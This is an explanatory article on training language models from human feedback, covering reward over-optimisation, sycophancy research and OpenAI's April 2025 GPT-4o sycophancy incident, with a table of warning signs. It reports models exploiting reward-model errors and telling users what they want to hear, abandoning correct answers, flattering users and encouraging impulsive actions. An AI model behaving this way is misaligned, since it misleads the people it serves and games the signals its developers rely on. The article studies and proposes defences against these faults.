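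*Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) separates two faults that a better test should count. An explanation contains a factual hallucination if it mentions a feature the product doesn't have. It is inconsistent with the user's preferences if it promotes a feature the user doesn't care about. Praising a phone's excellent camera to someone who only wants long battery life is accurate but unhelpful.

### A test of factuality, coherence and safety

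These studies contain very little evidence on whether training on human feedback makes recommendation or advertising text more factual, coherent or safe.

| System or study | Output | Main training signal | Check on the quality of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdLlama | Advertisements | Past clicks | No accuracy or policy results |
| El and Zou | Sales pitches | Choices and comments by simulated buyers | AI judge of misrepresentation |
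| ToolRec | Suggested searches | Clicks, with adjusted weights | AI judge of relevance |
| AIGQ | Suggested searches | Predicted clicks and overlap with reference searches | No accuracy or safety results |
| GenRec | Product codes | Predicted engagement, clicks and purchases | Not applicable |
| OneRec | Video codes | Predicted engagement | Not applicable |

The live results for AdLlama, ToolRec and AIGQ are good evidence that such systems can attract more clicks. The offline evaluation of RedNote's AI search, in which experts compared the accuracy of written answers, provides more evidence on quality than any of them.

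A retailer could run the missing test on its product descriptions by making three copies of one supervised model. It would leave the first unchanged, train the second on clicks, and train the third on the preferences of people who compare descriptions with access to the product records. All three would describe the same products under the same length limit, and the retailer would randomly assign each shopper to one model's descriptions.

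Checkers who don't know which version produced a description would then compare each claim with the product record and count true and false claims separately. The retailer would need to check about 3,800 descriptions from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% in the share with a false claim. Other raters could judge whether the text is clear and consistent, and whether too many descriptions sound alike.

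To test safety, the retailer would measure both violations and over-refusals on a set of difficult products, such as food supplements that attract unproven medical claims. Purchases, returns and a short survey after delivery would measure satisfaction better than clicks, because customers have seen the product by the time they return it or answer the survey.

An advertising platform would also have to count how often people see each text. Suppose an advertiser runs one accurate advertisement and one misleading one, and the misleading one attracts more clicks, so the delivery system shows it 4,000 times and the accurate one 1,000 times. The misleading advertisement is then half of the texts but 80% of what people see.

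## Recognising training that has gone too far

A reward model predicts human judgements well only for text similar to the answers people compared to train it. Early in reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes such answers, so a higher score usually means a better answer. Each update makes high-scoring answers more common, including any that the reward model overrates. The chatbot gradually starts writing kinds of answers that no labeller has judged. At some point, real quality falls while the score keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation.

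Suppose labellers compared answers of 50 to 200 words and usually preferred the longer one because it explained more. The reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. Training first lengthens the chatbot's answers from 100 words to 200, and users are pleased. But the reward model's training data contained no answers that were too long, so further training lengthens them to 600 words. These answers score even higher, though few people finish reading them.

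### The curve in the summarisation study

Stiennon and colleagues looked for this turning point with an early version of their reward model. They trained summarisers with different KL penalties, so that some stayed close to the supervised model and others moved far from it. Labellers then compared each summariser's output with the summaries the Reddit users had written.

Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, labellers' ratings fell further and further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually higher predicted scores corresponded to lower ratings. The predicted reward kept rising, so a developer watching only that measure would have missed the decline.

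The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons does little to reveal training that has gone too far, because those comparisons involve the same kinds of summary as its training data. Doubling the number of comparisons also raised accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the reward model's size raised it by about 1.8.

### A formula for the rise and fall

Measuring the whole curve with human labels is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these pairs to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then trained a language model on each smaller model's scores. They used the gold model's scores to check whether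 the answers had really improved.

For reinforcement learning, the real gain followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_R \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

Here KL is the divergence between the trained model and its starting point, so $d$ measures how far training has moved it. The constant $\alpha$ reflects how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta_R$ (not the KL penalty's $\beta$) how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta_R = 0.4$, the formula gives:

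| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.79 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta_R - 1}$, here about 4.5, and disappears at 2.7 times that distance, while the small reward model's own score keeps growing roughly in proportion to $d$. Larger reward models had a lower $\beta_R$ and much the same $\alpha$. In this example, lowering $\beta_R$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak to a distance of 10.3 and raises the peak gain to 3.1, so a modestly better reward model can allow much more training.

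Best-of-n sampling followed a similar curve, $d(\alpha - \beta_R d)$, with its own constants. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method can't be used to set a safe limit for the other.

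The study's riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" shows what over-optimisation looks like. A small reward model picked "A sponge" from ten answers and a description of a tornado from 100. The small model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold model's score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. But from 30,000 answers the small model picked a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. The gold model has faults too, and the experiment can't measure the harm from faults the two models share, or from labellers who choose answers for bad reasons.

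Gao and colleagues distinguish two main causes of over-optimisation, the first of which is noise. If half the variation in scores is random error, about half of any rise in the score is real, at least when both quality and error follow a bell curve. Noise alone would slow improvement but never reverse it. The reversal probably comes from the second cause, the move into unfamiliar answers, where a rule such as "longer is better" no longer holds.

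### How much training the comparisons can support

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small reward models did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times brought no improvement, but training on four times as many new comparisons helped substantially.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the real gain from $M$ comparisons:

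$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the largest KL divergence allowed, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of answer quality, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that would suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, which grows with the number of comparisons, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit and mainly exploits the reward model's mistakes. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising $K$ by only about 2.3. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by 37%.

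In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, the best achievable gain grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, although $\ln M$ fitted almost as well. Nobody knows $p$ for a real chatbot, so developers can't use the formula to decide when to stop training. It does suggest that returns diminish quickly when they buy more comparisons of the same kind. The researchers have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or reinforcement learning.

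Training can also go too far with methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits these methods when quality is measured by win rates as judged by GPT-4.

### Sycophancy in the preference data

A reward model that overrates long answers is predicting its labellers' preferences incorrectly. Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice, can arise even when those predictions are correct, because people sometimes prefer agreement to the truth.

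Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in four ways:

- They asked for comments on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions. The comments became more positive when the user claimed to like the text, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.
- They answered correct replies with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
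- They added a wrong suggestion to a question, along with "but I'm really not sure". This cut accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most.
- They asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

To look for the cause, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. The labels covered 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's views. A regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the crowdworkers' choices, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers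 also had an advantage.

The researchers then wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and compared replies that convincingly agreed with the user with replies that corrected the error. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a brief correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error scored much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also chose the agreeing reply in some cases, more often on the harder misconceptions. Each agreeing reply had an advantage because it was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so the test is a fair model of what heavy optimisation might produce, but not of ordinary replies.

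Biased comments and repeated errors about poets both increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning with this reward model. But using the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers made an assistant less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

### When training makes sycophancy worse

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why the effect can go either way. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and sort the possible replies into those that agree and those that correct the user. For the best possible model under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, their result amounts to

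$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{new}}(\text{correct})} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{old}}(\text{correct})} \times \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}$$

where $m$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the old model's replies of each kind. Suppose the old model agrees 20% of the time, every agreeing reply scores 0.2 higher than every correction, and $\beta$ is 0.1. As in the earlier example about calibration, the odds grow about 7.4-fold, so the new model agrees 65% of the time. If the corrections scored 0.2 higher, agreement would fall to about 3%.

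The exponential gives great weight to the highest scores, so a few very well-written replies that agree with the user can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions that included a false belief. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt, and the agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of prompts. When they picked the reply with the highest reward from several, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the supervised model it started from.

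They also suggest that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answer, because that person may believe a mistake in the prompt. They haven't tested this, but it is a reason to be cautious about thumbs-up data, which always comes from the person who asked.

### Evidence that sycophancy starts earlier

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers have released a copy from each stage of training. The first test counts how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user argues against it. The second counts how often it sides with the user's stated opinion (50% would be neutral). The third measures advice that flatters the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. All figures are percentages.

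| Test | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
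| Gives flattering advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase, from 81.8% to 93.5% for OLMo 3, came during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which doesn't use human preferences. The final scores are all high, so these models remain strongly sycophantic, whatever the cause.

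These results don't rule out human feedback as a cause of sycophancy. Much of the supervised training data came from commercial chatbots that had already undergone preference training, and the open models may have learned sycophancy from them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure this influence. They also found that in all three models' preference data, the chosen answers scored as more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, based on a pattern of activity inside the model.

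Studies disagree partly because researchers treat different behaviours as one. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. They gave each model multiple-choice questions, sometimes suggesting a wrong answer in the prompt and sometimes objecting after the model had answered.

Every pretrained model gave weight to suggestions in the prompt, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's. The tendency to give in to objections that gave no reason mostly appeared after pretraining. The pretrained models usually kept their correct answers, while the released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly. This tendency was present after SFT, and DPO then reduced it in Tulu 3 but increased it in OLMo 2.

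The pretrained models in Yang and colleagues' table gave up correct answers far more often. Users in that study argued in four increasingly forceful steps, ending with citing sources, and the pretrained models also produced many malformed replies. The two studies' results for pretrained models therefore differ, but in both, sycophancy is well established before preference training starts.

Yao and colleagues also show how a common test can mislead. An answer changes only if the suggestion outweighs the model's confidence:

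$$\text{push} \ge \ln p(\text{own answer}) - \ln p(\text{suggested answer})$$

When a user suggests an answer, the push is how much the suggestion narrows the gap in natural log probability between the model's own answer and the suggested one. If a model gives its own answer 60% and the suggested one 20%, the gap is 1.1, and a push of 1.5 changes the answer. If training raises the model's own answer to 95% and lowers the suggested one to 1%, the gap is 4.6, and the same push doesn't change the answer. The model looks less sycophantic because it has become more confident, including in its wrong answers, but the suggestion influences it just as much.

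All these models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters in the main tests. The evidence supports the limited conclusion that preference training makes sycophancy worse when the reward favours agreement, but is not its only source. To find out how preference training affects a particular chatbot, a developer has to test the model immediately before and after that stage.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

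The best-known failure of this kind began on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, newer data and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company published no ablation, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

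Offline tests of the update generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's safety tests focused on direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the positive test results and released the update.

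By Sunday 27 April, GPT-4o's sycophancy was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and on Monday began restoring the earlier model, a process that took about 24 hours. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

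OpenAI then changed its release rules. Problems with behaviour, such as hallucination, deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release even when A/B tests look good. The company added sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and planned to let volunteers try some versions early. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

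These rules address the main weakness in the process, which was that every measure that could stop the release either depended on users' approval or tested for something else. They don't guarantee that later models are free of the fault, which also appeared in some of Claude Fable 5.1's conversations about self-harm in 2026.

### Warning signs and responses

| Warning sign | How to detect it | Response |
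|---|---|---|
| The reward rises but human ratings stall or fall | Save a copy of the model at regular intervals and have people compare each copy with the starting model | Go back to the best copy, then collect new comparisons of its answers |
| Stock phrases multiply | Count repeated phrases per 1,000 answers before and after training | Find the reward or examples that favour the phrase and give them less weight |
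| Answers grow steadily longer or shorter | Track average length for each type of request | Add a length term to the reward and compare models at equal length |
| Agreement with false statements rises | Ask the same questions plainly, with a wrong suggestion, and with an objection afterwards | Change the reward, check the demonstrations and test again |
| Testers are uneasy although the scores look good | Ask them for specific conversations | Delay the release and build a test for the fault |

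Suppose people compare four copies of a model, saved in order during training, with the starting model, 400 times each. The copies win 60%, 66%, 61% and 52% of the time, while the reward rises from each copy to the next. The drop from 66% to 61% could be chance, but the drop to 52% almost certainly isn't, so the developer should go back to the second or third copy. The test should include prompts from outside the training set, since a gap between the results on two sets of prompts was the clearest warning before version 12 of Meta's social chatbot failed.

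Stopping early has good support. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did no better than ending training sooner, although they warn that other settings might change this. The case for fresh comparisons is more theoretical. According to their formula, splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta_R\, d \ln k$ to the real gain. In the example above, two rounds would add about 1.25 to a gain of 1.79. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last, and the researchers did not test it.

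The main evidence on stock phrases is Meta's experiment with hearts, where the repeated goodbyes appeared only at the higher weight. One experiment is weak evidence, but reducing a weight is easy to try.

Drift in answer length is a symptom of over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues saw InstructGPT-style models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a length correction did not reduce over-optimisation and might have made it worse. Developers who correct for length should therefore keep checking human ratings.

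Changing the reward can reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation they gave Claude 2's reward model with a request for truthful answers, and the answers it selected were consistently less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in sycophancy is $\beta \ln(m_{\text{agree}}/m_{\text{correct}})$. In the earlier example this is 0.2, equal to the agreeing replies' advantage. They did not train a model this way, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling. The method needs a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them.

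Collecting more ratings of the usual kind is less promising, because Wen and colleagues found that hurried judges accept many convincing errors. The demonstrations may also be worth checking, since Yang and colleagues found that the training examples with the strongest signs of sycophancy came from supervised data.

Whichever change the developer makes, the new test should include objections that are correct. Suppose a chatbot abandons 40% of its right answers and corrects 70% of its wrong ones when a user objects, and retraining cuts these rates to 10% and 20%. If 70 of every 100 objections are justified, the old version ends up with the right answer in 67 of the 100 conversations and the new one in 41.
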